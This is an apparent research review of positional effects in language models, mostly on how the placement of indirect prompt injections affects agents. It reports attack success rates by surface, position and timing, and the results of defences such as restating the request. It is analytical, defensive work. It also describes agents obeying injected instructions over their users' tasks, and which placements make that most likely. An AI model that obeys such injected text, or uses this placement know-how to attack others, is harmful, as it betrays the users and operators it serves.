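Order can matter even when a model attends to the whole prompt, because the causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 models of up to 9 billion parameters on four datasets of multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. The lower figure was nearly the same as the accuracy with no passage at all.

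Unfamiliarity with the passage-last format explains little of the gap. The gap was almost identical in base models and their instruction-trained versions, and five worked examples raised passage-last accuracy by only 3.1 points. Failure to recall the options does not explain it either, since the models could repeat them at least as accurately with the passage last as with the passage first.

The remaining explanation is that when the passage comes after the options, the causal mask keeps information from the passage out of the options' internal vectors. The last token can still read both, but it has to match the passage to options that the model processed without it. Models that read the prompt without a causal mask do not have this problem. The gap was 0.02 points in BERT and similar models, whose tokens can all read one another, and 2.3 points in Flan-T5, which uses a causal mask only when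 writing its answer.

Ok and Lee then changed what the options could take in:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.3% |
| The same, with the options blocked from reading the passage | 42.5% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.5% |
| The same, with option vectors copied from the passage-first prompt | 60.5% |
| Question, options, passage, options again | 62.8% |

The last two rows support the explanation, although neither change closes the gap. The blocking result is harder to interpret because blocking pushed accuracy well below the ordinary passage-last score, so it probably disrupted the models in ways that reversing the order does not. Asking the models to reason step by step halved the gap to 7.5 points, as the explanation would lead us to expect, since the reasoning tokens can attend to the whole prompt.

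The same limit applies in an agent's prompt, where the user's request usually comes before the web page. If the request were repeated after the page, the model could take the page into account when processing the second copy.

### Attention sinks

The token that receives the most attention is often irrelevant to the task. Xiao, Tian and colleagues found this while trying to save memory (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023). A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Discarding the oldest should do little harm, since the next word depends mostly on recent text.

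Xiao and colleagues used perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, to measure the harm from dropping a text's first tokens. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity was 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks.

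They explained sinks by the softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1. Even when no token is relevant to a head, its attention must go somewhere, and the first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that models learn to leave so many heads idle because sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated attention blends the tokens until the model can no longer distinguish them. In Gemma 7B, the effect of changing one word in a prompt spread much further through the model when they removed the first token. They also found stronger sinks in larger models, as their theory predicts. Their explanation is compatible with the softmax one, which covers why spare attention must go somewhere but not why leaving it spare is useful.

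How sinks form is less settled. According to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), the first token's vector in Llama-2-7B suddenly grows very large around the second layer, which is also where the sink appears. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys are unusually small, so its high scores come from the direction of the keys rather than their size. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the sink in that model to one circuit, but each component of that circuit is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks, so there may be no single mechanism. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes weaker sinks at other tokens, which arise in middle layers and may last for only some of the layers that follow.

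Sinks in real models show, as the four-token example did, that a token with a large attention weight need not have a large influence. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B went to the first token in a typical prompt. In a Gemma head they examined closely, the first token had the smallest value vector, so attending to it left the residual stream almost unchanged.

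This does not contradict the key-value results, because Yu and colleagues compared the attention weight on the same kind of item at different positions, where the value vectors are likely to be similar. Comparing the weight on an attention sink with the weight on a sentence is much less informative.

Some sinks do carry information, however. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in transformers that process images. Some had tiny value vectors and let a head do nothing, while others had values of ordinary size and sent the same information to many positions. The two kinds had similar attention patterns and could be distinguished only by their values and outputs.

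Several designs reduce sinks or give them a fixed place. One adds 1 to the softmax denominator, so a head's weights can sum to less than 1. Another puts a trainable token at the start of every text. Xiao and colleagues tried both in models with 160 million parameters. The model with the trainable token needed to keep only that token to remain stable, while the one with the altered softmax still relied on several early tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) lists other approaches, including clipping attention and adding gates that let a head shrink its output directly. In the image models of Fesser and colleagues, gates eliminated the do-nothing sinks but increased the kind that spreads information. Weakening a sink therefore does not guarantee that the freed attention goes to useful text, and attention weights may not be comparable between models with different designs.

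### Finding a fact and following an instruction

A position bias in retrieving facts need not carry over to following injected instructions. In a retrieval test, the question directs the model to the fact, whereas nothing in the user's request directs it to an injected instruction. A model that overlooks text in the middle of a page may overlook an instruction there, but a model that retrieves text perfectly from the whole page may still not follow the instruction.

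In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved a task instead of a fact, which is closer to moving an instruction. They put a school maths question at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of filler, with 50 questions per condition. When the filler was solved maths problems, Qwen 2.5-7B answered 94% of the questions correctly when they came at the end of the longest prompts and none when they came in the middle. Accuracy changed by no more than 4 points in three of the four newest models, but fell by 32 points in MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

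When the filler was unanswered questions, all four of the newest models lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and the length. With news and encyclopedia text as filler, most of the five older models lost little or nothing. When those five got a question in the middle wrong, 76% of their answers matched the answer to one of the filler questions, compared with 22% when the question was at the end. The models had often answered the wrong question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of position from interference by similar questions. Position may matter most when several requests compete, as they do in a prompt injection, although no request in these tests came from an untrusted source.

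Position can affect safety behaviour differently from retrieval. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), researchers split harmful requests into fragments and placed them in different parts of a long input. The share of safe responses stayed fairly stable wherever the fragments were, with no marked dip or peak in the middle.

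## Moving an injected instruction within one prompt

Since 2023, researchers have tested the same injected instruction at different positions in a prompt. It has usually had more effect near the end of a document than near the start. There are clear exceptions, and most of these experiments changed several kinds of distance at once.

### An early test on retrieved passages

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, gave models a question and a search result that contained the answer. They added a second question to the search result, which also contained the answer to that question, and told the models to ignore any instructions there. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-2 and six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

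The researchers used two measures. The performance drop rate is the share of its accuracy on the user's question that a model loses when the injected question is present. The instruction discrimination rate is accuracy on the user's question divided by the sum of the accuracies on both questions, so 1 means the model gets only the user's question right and 0 means it gets only the injected one right. Suppose accuracy on the user's question falls from 80% to 40%, and the model answers the injected question correctly in 20% of trials. The drop rate is then 50% and the discrimination rate is 0.67. Neither measure is an attack success rate, since a model can answer both questions. Annotators who read 100 responses from each model found that Claude-2 and Zephyr-7B tended to answer both.

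Li and colleagues put the injected question at the start, middle or end of the passage. The three most robust models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-2 and Vicuna-33B, were less sensitive to the question's position but still did clearly worse when it was at the end. The other five did worse the later it appeared. Li and colleagues concluded that weaker models focus too much on the latest part of the prompt and simply continue the text, while stronger ones take in the whole prompt.

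That reading is plausible, but they did not measure attention. Because the user's question came before the passage, an injected question at the end of the passage was both closest to the answer and furthest from the user's question. Either distance could explain the result.

### Long documents

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, ran a similar test on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. They used four tasks, each with its own attack goal: a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 in a paper review, a "qualified" verdict on a CV, an attacker's link in an email summary, and approval of a code change. They had GPT-5 write 100 documents for each task and added real ones, such as rejected conference papers and emails from the company Enron.

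They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B. With no defence, their strongest fixed wording succeeded in 68–100% of trials, depending on the model and task. Newer models did not all resist it: it averaged 61% on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B. They ran the position test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Task | No injection | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 3% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
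| CV screening | 7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 0% | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 13% | 53% | 85% | 87% |

Each rate comes from 100 documents, so a rate near 50% is uncertain by almost ten points in either direction. The 34-point rise in code review is far too large to be chance, but the rise in email summaries could be. In every task, the injected instruction was about as effective in the middle as at the end. If later text simply had more influence, the end would have been more effective than the middle, and a "lost in the middle" pattern would have made the middle the weakest position. An explanation of the code review result therefore needs to account for why the instruction was weak at the front.

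The surrounding text may partly explain the effect of position, because it changed whenever the instruction moved. In papers, the instruction moved from the introduction to the methods and then the conclusion. In CVs it moved from education to work experience to a footnote, and in emails the middle position was inside an attachment. Across four templates with different layouts, the success rate stayed at 100% for papers and CVs but ranged from 70% to 81% for emails and from 75% to 87% for code. Changing the template affected the email results about as much as moving the instruction did.

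### Ceilings and floors

The 100% rates for CVs do not show that position is irrelevant there, because a rate of 100% cannot rise. Suppose that moving an instruction multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a constant. In code review the odds rose from 53:47 to 87:13, or about sixfold. From other starting points, the same sixfold increase would give:

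| Success at the front | Success at the end | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 5 points |
| 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| 53% | 87% | 34 points |
| 90% | 98% | 8 points |
| 99% | 99.8% | 1 point |

A sample of 100 documents is too small to distinguish a 99% success rate from 99.8%. Robust models create the opposite problem, because attacks on them rarely succeed. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a standard attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of trials. A sixfold increase in the odds would still leave that rate below 2%.

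A fair comparison of positions therefore needs an instruction whose wording succeeds about half the time. In *LongPIBench*, the same attack succeeded on only 42% of the real CVs, so they would have suited this comparison better than the synthetic ones.

### Where the end is not the best place

Several other studies report results for different positions. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) put distracting text in the user's prompt and measured how much the accuracy of reasoning models fell. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) moved one sentence within the text of multiple-choice tasks. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) hid an instruction in conference papers and counted how often Gemini 3 Flash raised its rating of papers it had first scored below 8.

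Two studies concern attacks that plant false or harmful entries in an agent's long-term memory: *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) and *Hidden in Memory* (2026). *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) moved an instruction within a README file, in two forms. The results were:

| Study | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, accuracy lost | 48.7% | 52.5% | 60.4% |
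| *Antares-Smaug*, released model | 35% | 46% | 51% |
| *Antares-Smaug*, earlier version | 12% | 24% | 30% |
| Li, Xiong and colleagues | 73.4% | 58.2% | 91.1% |
| *When Malicious Instructions Persist* | 73.3% | in between | 59.6% |
| *Hidden in Memory*, Kimi-K2.6 | 6% | 58% | 3% |
| *Hidden in Memory*, GPT-5.5 | 3% | 8% | 4% |
| *Workspace Topology*, plain form | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| *Workspace Topology*, other form | 6% | 7% | 20% |

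The values in the first three rows rise steadily as the injection moves towards the end, and those in the fourth follow the U shape familiar from retrieval tests. Less detailed results also favour later text. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that injections succeeded more often in the later fields of a tool's response, and a preliminary analysis in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) found that the end of a CV was more effective than three other places. For agents that read several sources, Guo and colleagues found that the end of a source was often the most effective place, while the order of reading the sources made little difference.

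The two memory studies and the plain README instruction show that placing an injected instruction at the end does not always give it more influence. Kimi-K2.6 almost never accepted the attacker's text at the start or end of a document but accepted it more than half the time at three points in between. That test used a defence that marks untrusted text, which may have changed the usual pattern.

A fixed position bias less easily explains the README results, because changing the form of the instruction reversed the ranking of positions. *Workspace Topology* suggests that by the time an agent reaches a plain instruction late in the file, it has read enough to treat the text as documentation. This fits the causal mask, which lets tokens attend only to earlier text, so only a late instruction's tokens can draw on most of the file. Placing an instruction later may therefore increase its influence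 by bringing it closer to the answer, but also weaken it by making the instruction easier to recognise as part of a document.

Repeating an instruction gives a rough test of whether more injected text means more influence. In *Antares-Smaug*, using eight copies instead of one lowered the success rate from 51% to 44% in the released model and from 30% to 18% in the earlier version. In the paper reviews, one copy raised the ratings of 58% of papers, while nine copies raised the ratings of 51%. If influence added up over tokens, the extra copies should have increased these percentages. Neither study measured attention, so they cannot show whether the copies received more attention in total.

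An attacker may also be unable to choose the position of the injected text, because an outsider may not know the order in which an application combines several sources. *ObliInjection* (NDSS 2026) addresses this problem.

### Separating distance from length

When the user's request comes first, the distance from the request to the injection and the distance from the injection to the answer add up to nearly the whole prompt, so none of these three lengths can change alone. For example, adding text to the document increases at least one of the distances.

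This complicates the length test in *LongPIBench*. Liu and colleagues gave models a paper's abstract, then the abstract and two other sections, then the full paper, with the same attack each time. Without a defence, the attack's success rate was 92% with the abstract alone and barely changed as the text got longer. For MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, it rose from 0% to 2% and then 78%. With PromptLocate, which tries to find and remove injected text, it rose from 13% to 19% and then 45%.

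The full-paper figures match the benchmark's averages over all four tasks. The benchmark's separate results for paper review are 100% for MetaSecAlign and 56% for PromptLocate, which would make both rises steeper. Longer documents weakened these defences, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether this was because the extra text diluted the signal a defence relies on or because the injected instruction's position changed.

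None of the experiments above varies the two distances and the length separately. An experimenter could do so by putting neutral text, such as earlier turns of a conversation, before the user's request as well as after it. In this sketch, the figures are tokens of neutral text:

| Condition | Before the request | From request to injection | From injection to answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
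| Baseline | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Further from the request | 1,000 | 7,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Further from the answer | 1,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 12,000 |
| Longer prompt | 12,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |

Each of the last three rows changes one of the three quantities from the baseline. The request's position still changes, so every condition needs trials without an injection to check that the model can find and carry out the request. Shuffling the same paragraphs between trials would prevent any one position from always having the same surrounding text. Dividing the text into pages at different points would show whether being at the top or bottom of a page matters in itself.

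The injected request should also fit the user's task equally well in every condition. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) warns that an injected request to send an email looks more natural when the user has asked for an email than when the task is unrelated to email. An experiment would need about 390 independent trials per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference around a 50% success rate, nearly four times as many as *LongPIBench* used.

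### Restating the user's request

If models favour recent text, repeating the user's request after the untrusted document, a defence often called prompt sandwiching, should reduce attack success, especially in models that favour recent text most. An extra copy of the request before the document should help much less.

If repeating the user's question after the passage reduced the injection's influence, that alone would not prove the recency account, because the second copy also adds emphasis, and its tokens can attend to the passage, while the first copy's tokens cannot. Li, Peng and colleagues avoided the added emphasis in 2023 by moving the question after the passage instead of repeating it. This generally helped models resist the injection, but GPT-3.5-Turbo was an exception.

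More recent tests repeat the request. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, restated the task after each tool response, and Ma and colleagues tested a similar reminder. Both used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Dhouib and colleagues also used AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks. With fixed attack wording, the success rates were:

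| Benchmark and study | Model | No defence | Request restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 39.3% |
| AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 45.0% |
| AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentDojo, Dhouib and colleagues | Gemma 4 12B | 39.5% | 34.1% |
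| AgentDojo, Dhouib and colleagues | Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 11.7% | 6.3% |
| AgentDyn, Dhouib and colleagues | Gemma 4 12B | 53.4% | 56.1% |
| AgentDyn, Dhouib and colleagues | Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 17.6% | 11.9% |

Restating the request helped in seven of the eight comparisons, but by very different amounts. The largest proportional reductions were in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, which already resisted most attacks. The reminder may work best in models that have learned to prioritize the user's request. If so, recency is only part of the explanation. Ma and colleagues also found that tests with fixed wording often overestimate how well defences work, so these reductions may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

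The defence barely worked in long documents. Averaged over the four *LongPIBench* tasks, it lowered attack success from 98% to 96%. Both rates are close to 100%, and the undefended rates for email and code are higher than those the paper gives elsewhere for the same model and wording. On the real CVs, the attack failed often enough for an effect in either direction to show, but putting the user's request last did not help: the attack succeeded 42% of the time without the defence and 43% with it.

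Repeating the request can also affect how well agents perform when there is no attack. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results from AgentDojo's published logs for 76 tasks. Agents completed 82.9% of tasks when the request was repeated and 67.1% when it was not. Dhouib and colleagues found the opposite effect. When the request was repeated, Gemma's score fell from 57% to 33% on BFCL, a test of tool use over several turns, and Nemotron's fell from 21.3% to 12.9% on WorkBench, a set of workplace tasks.

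## Where agents encounter injected text

The tests above mostly put an injected instruction into a prompt that the model was certain to receive. But an agent assembles much of its prompt as it works, one tool result at a time. Injected text can reach the agent from many kinds of sources and at different steps, or not at all if the agent finishes its task before opening the file or message that contains it.

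Each new tool result goes at the end of the prompt, so an injected instruction is close to the agent's next action when the agent first reads it, whichever tool returned it. Later results then push it further away. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured the position of injected text when Qwen3-8B first read it in AgentDojo tasks. The text ended 96% of the way through the prompt in the median banking task, and at the very end in the median task on the messaging app Slack. Of the runs in which the agent obeyed the instruction, it acted at the step where it first read the text in 29% of the banking runs and 66% of the Slack runs.

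In a single prompt, later text is closer to the answer. But when an agent opens a file late in a task, that file is no closer to the agent's next action than an earlier file was to the action that followed it. Experiments on agents therefore need to treat reading order and distance to the answer as separate variables, along with the type of source and the injected text's position within it.

### Delivery and obedience

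An attack on an agent succeeds only if the agent reads the injected text and then obeys it, so the attack success rate is the product of a delivery rate and an obedience rate. Suppose an experimenter puts the same request for rhyme in a README file and a data file, and runs the agent 100 times with each:

| | README | Data file |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent opens the file | 10 | 80 |
| Runs in which it rhymes | 8 | 16 |
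| ASR | 8% | 16% |
| Conditional ASR | 80% | 20% |

The data file has twice the README's plain ASR but only a quarter of its conditional ASR. Someone deciding whether to deploy this agent needs the plain rate, while researchers studying how placement changes a model's response to text need the conditional rate.

Conditional ASR is imprecise when the agent reads the injected text in only a few runs. Eight successes in ten readings, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 94%. Those runs may also be unrepresentative. An agent that opens documentation only when it is unsure how to proceed may be especially receptive to instructions at that point.

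*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses finer outcome categories. A language model uses the record of each run to label the agent's response, with separate labels for when the agent never read the injected text, read it without visibly reacting, or passed a conflict back to the user.

An agent that explores more should encounter more injected text, but this is unlikely to fully explain why some models are easier to attack than others. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks with 56 attacks. Models that took more steps on clean versions of the tasks tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.50. Across runs of the same model, however, run length and attack success had no relationship. Nguyen and colleagues do not treat the correlation as causal.

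### One instruction on 36 surfaces

The most systematic study of placement so far is *Where You Inject Matters*. Guo and colleagues needed tasks long enough for an agent to visit many sources, so they combined or extended tasks from existing benchmarks, making ten tasks for each of three testbeds:

| Testbed | Source of the tasks | Surfaces | Attack goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2, with 2–5 tasks joined together | 19 | 7 |
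| Tool use | AgentDojo, with 6–8 tasks joined together | 13 | 12 |
| Workflow | DecodingTrust-Agent, with extra steps added | 4 | 5 |

For each attack goal, the researchers put the same text at the start, middle or end of every surface. In the coding testbed, they first ran each task three times without an attack and kept only the files that the agent opened every time. After each attack, they checked whether the injected text appeared word for word in what the agent had retrieved. Scripts determined whether the attack had worked by inspecting the final state of the files and accounts, so no language model had to judge success.

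The results varied widely by surface. Giving every column of the published results equal weight produces these average conditional ASRs:

| Testbed and model | Average conditional ASR by surface |
|---|---|
| Coding, GPT-5.4 | README 26%, TODO 18%, data files 10%, code files 6% |
| Workflow, GPT-5.4 | Slack 7%, GitHub 5%, Confluence 2%, Jira 0% |
| Tool use, GPT-4o | Web pages and reviews 61%, local files and bank transactions 44%, calendar 42%, cloud drive 29%, email 28% |

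The 2.6-fold difference between documentation and other files comes from the coding row. The averages don't show the large differences between attack goals. GPT-5.4 never carried out two of the goals from any of these coding surfaces.

Guo and colleagues call the pattern the trust region effect, meaning that an agent behaves as if it trusted some regions of its environment more than others. They stress that they observed behaviour and did not measure trust inside the model.

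File length does not seem to explain the pattern. Among 15 files from the original coding tasks, longer files had slightly lower attack success, but this could be due to chance (rank correlation −0.34, p = 0.22). Task length mattered more. Conditional ASR was 24% when the coding task was a single Terminal-Bench task, 12% when it combined two or three, and 11% when it combined four or five. Documentation remained the most effective injection surface at every task length.

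A more serious complication is that the user began every combined coding task by telling the agent to get familiar with the project and skim the relevant files, including any documentation, for context. This gave documentation a role in the task that a file of temperature readings did not have. Some of the README's advantage may come from this request and not from a general trust in README files.

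READMEs also often contain genuine instructions. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions in files and tool results as steps it had to complete before the user's task. It still completed the user's task in 94% of attacked runs. An agent that behaves this way would be most vulnerable where a list of preliminary steps looks normal.

### Start, middle and end

Moving the injected text within a surface keeps the source the same. Guo and colleagues report these conditional ASRs:

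| Testbed and model | Start | Middle | End | Odds at the end compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% | 1.6 times |
| Workflow, GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 2.6 times |
| Coding, GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% | 1.0 times |

Injected text was most effective at the end in all three testbeds, but position made almost no difference in the coding results. The workflow difference is large as a ratio but rests on few successes. If each combination of the ten tasks, five goals and four surfaces ran once, there were at most 200 trials per position, and the rates correspond to roughly 5 and 11 successes. The tool-use result is the most convincing, and it comes from the oldest of the eight models.

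Guo and colleagues attribute the advantage to recency, since text at the end of a surface is closer to the agent's next action. If they are right, the size of the surface should matter, because moving an instruction from top to bottom shifts it by a few dozen tokens in a short calendar entry but could shift it by thousands in a long file. They do not report the effect by distance in tokens, so the table cannot show whether the advantage depends on distance or on being last in the document.

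### Agents that ignore and agents that obey

The same injected text had very different effects on the eight agents. Their conditional ASRs, averaged over all placements, were:

| Model | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
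| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6% |

GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models followed injected instructions so rarely that their results provide almost no evidence about placement. In tool use, only GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed them often enough to show differences between surfaces. The evidence for the trust region effect therefore comes from about five models, and it is unknown whether the effect would appear in the most resistant models under a stronger attack.

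Where the effect was visible, the most influential surfaces differed between models. In tool use, GPT-4o was most susceptible to web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini was more susceptible to shared documents and calendar entries. In coding, GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.6 all followed documentation more than code or data. Gemini's rate for documentation was also high, but it opened those files too rarely for the figure to be reliable. Models of this kind all use a causal mask, so a bias from the mask alone would not explain why the ranking of surfaces differs between models. Differences in training are a more plausible explanation.

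The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded in a simple command-line agent and replayed them with the same model in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22% succeeded again. Because they replayed only successful attacks, some would have failed on a rerun even in the original agent. Jia and colleagues found that two runs of the same attacked task gave the same result in 65–94% of cases when the model reasoned before acting, compared with 90–99% when it did not.

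Most failed attacks produced no visible resistance. For the tool-use tasks, Guo and colleagues sorted the cases in which the agent read the injected text but the attack failed:

| What the agent did | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the text | 81.3% | 66.8% |
| Refused openly | 0.7% | 33.2% |
| Tried to obey and failed | 18.0% | 0.0% |

The last row shows that even conditional ASR can understate obedience. Attacks on GPT-4o failed in about 56% of the times it read the injected text, but in 18% of those failures it had attempted the attacker's task. Counting these attempts would raise its obedience rate from about 44% to 54%.

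Nguyen and colleagues found open refusal even rarer, at no more than 1% of attacked runs for any of their 19 models, including 0.2% for GPT-5.4. Some of the difference comes from their labeling method. The judge gave each run one label, so a run in which the agent mentioned the injection and then completed the user's task could be labeled "not compromised" instead of a refusal.

When an agent ignores injected text, either of two internal processes could be responsible, and they look the same in records of its behaviour. The model may have drawn little information from the text, as an explanation based on attention would suggest. Or it may have represented the instruction clearly, including the fact that it came from a tool, and continued with the user's task without comment.

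### Early or late in the task

Three studies tested whether injected text works better when an agent meets it early. Their answers appear to conflict, but they varied different things:

| | Guo and colleagues | *ToolHazard* | *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | One workflow task, 1,440 runs | 87 tasks averaging 15.6 steps | 20 tasks designed for three tool calls |
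| Models | GPT-5.4 | Seven in the benchmark, from GPT-5 to Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| What changed | Order in which the agent read four sources | Injection at the earliest, second-earliest or a random reachable point | Which tool call returned the injection |
| Same sources at every stage | Yes | No | No |
| Runs counted | Only those that read the text | All | All, with reading inferred from the number of calls |
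| Result | Little difference | Earlier was stronger | Earlier was much stronger |

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* provides enough detail to separate delivery from obedience. "ReAct" refers to a common design in which an agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls. For GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

| Tool call with the injection | Runs that read it | Obeyed after reading it | ASR |
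|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 (67%) | 60% |
| 2nd | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 20% |
| 3rd | 7 of 20 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 10% |
| 4th | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| 5th | 1 of 20 | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The attack success rate (ASR) falls from 60% to 20% mostly because the agent reads the injected text less often. In one task, the user asked what meetings were scheduled for the week. The agent read and obeyed the injected instruction when it was in the calendar, but when it was in the contact list, the agent answered from the calendar and never opened the contacts. At the measured obedience rate, the ASR would have been 51% instead of 20% if 90% of runs had read the injection at the second call.

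Obedience also fell, from 67% at the first call to 29% at the third. The paper suggests that by then the agent has read enough ordinary results to treat the injection as irrelevant to its task. That is plausible, but with samples of 18 and 7, the drop could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.18, Fisher's exact test). The later measurements also come from tasks in which the agent kept going, and they involve different tools, such as a contact list instead of a calendar. The zeros at the fourth and fifth calls mean little because no task required more than three calls.

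Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the injected instruction. When the instruction was in the first tool's output, the model answered 9 of the 20 requests without calling any tool, so the instruction never reached it. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and did not follow the instruction. Reporting only an attack success rate (ASR) of zero would make all 20 runs look like resistance.

*ToolHazard* used longer tasks and found that earlier injections consistently did better. Three factors could contribute to this result. First, the paper chose only injection points that the agent had reached in runs without an attack, but the agent may not reach them during an attack, and the benchmark counts all runs, including any in which the agent never reaches the injected text. Second, a later injection leaves fewer steps in which to carry out the attacker's task. Third, a later injection point is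 usually in a different tool or field, so the source changes along with the timing.

Only Guo and colleagues balanced the order of the sources. They rewrote one task so that the agent read Slack, GitHub, Confluence and Jira in each of the 24 possible orders. Conditional ASR, which counts only runs in which the agent read the injection, was 6.8% when the agent read the injected source first, 3.5% when second, 5.4% when third and 4.9% when fourth. The averages by source varied more, from 6.9% for Slack to 1.4% for Jira.

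This is the best design of the three, but it used an attack that seldom worked. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rate were 4.4–10.4% for the first source and 1.9–6.2% for the second, so the first source could still have a two-to-one advantage. The evidence for differences between sources is not much stronger, since the intervals for Slack (4.7–10.1%) and Jira (0.4–4.8%) also overlap slightly. By contrast, the wording that *ToolHazard* used for its timing test succeeded in 31–76% of its main trials, depending on the model, so a timing effect would have been much easier to detect.

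The studies are therefore compatible. Text in an early source has a clear advantage when agents often stop before reaching later ones. It is uncertain whether early text also has more influence once the agent has read it, and the answer may depend on the model. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer from screenshots, with an injected instruction in either the first screenshot or a later one. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late injections and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to early ones.

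### Text in the part of a page the task needs

Source and position also vary within a website. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, used copies of six popular sites and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked an injected button or link. On a copy of LinkedIn, they asked agents to assess a job candidate and put injected text in one of four places. In one version of the request, the user told the agent to check the "About" section of the candidate's profile. In the other, the user mentioned only the profile. The combined success rates for three open models were:

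| Place of the injection | User names the About section | User does not name it |
|---|---|---|
| Random post in the main feed | 1% | 4% |
| Candidate's post in the main feed | 7% | 9% |
| About section of the profile | 59% | 52% |
| Recommendations on the profile | 20% | 29% |

The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by model gives rates of only 16–30% for the About section, which cannot average to the combined figures. The About section still had the highest rate in five of the six comparisons in that breakdown.

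Early text had no advantage here. The agent started in the main feed and reached the profile by clicking the candidate's name, and injections were least effective in the feed. However, Korgul and colleagues did not check separately for each place whether the injected text reached the agent, and an agent may not have scrolled to a random post.

The injected text also replaced the original content. In the About section, this removed the information the user wanted, and some of the injected messages presented the click as necessary for seeing the content. An agent that found such a message where it expected an answer had more reason to click than an agent that came across one in a random post. In other tests on the same benchmark, small changes that made the message refer to the user's task also raised success rates. The About section's high rate may therefore be due more to its relevance to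 the task than to agents trusting profiles.

### Token position or source

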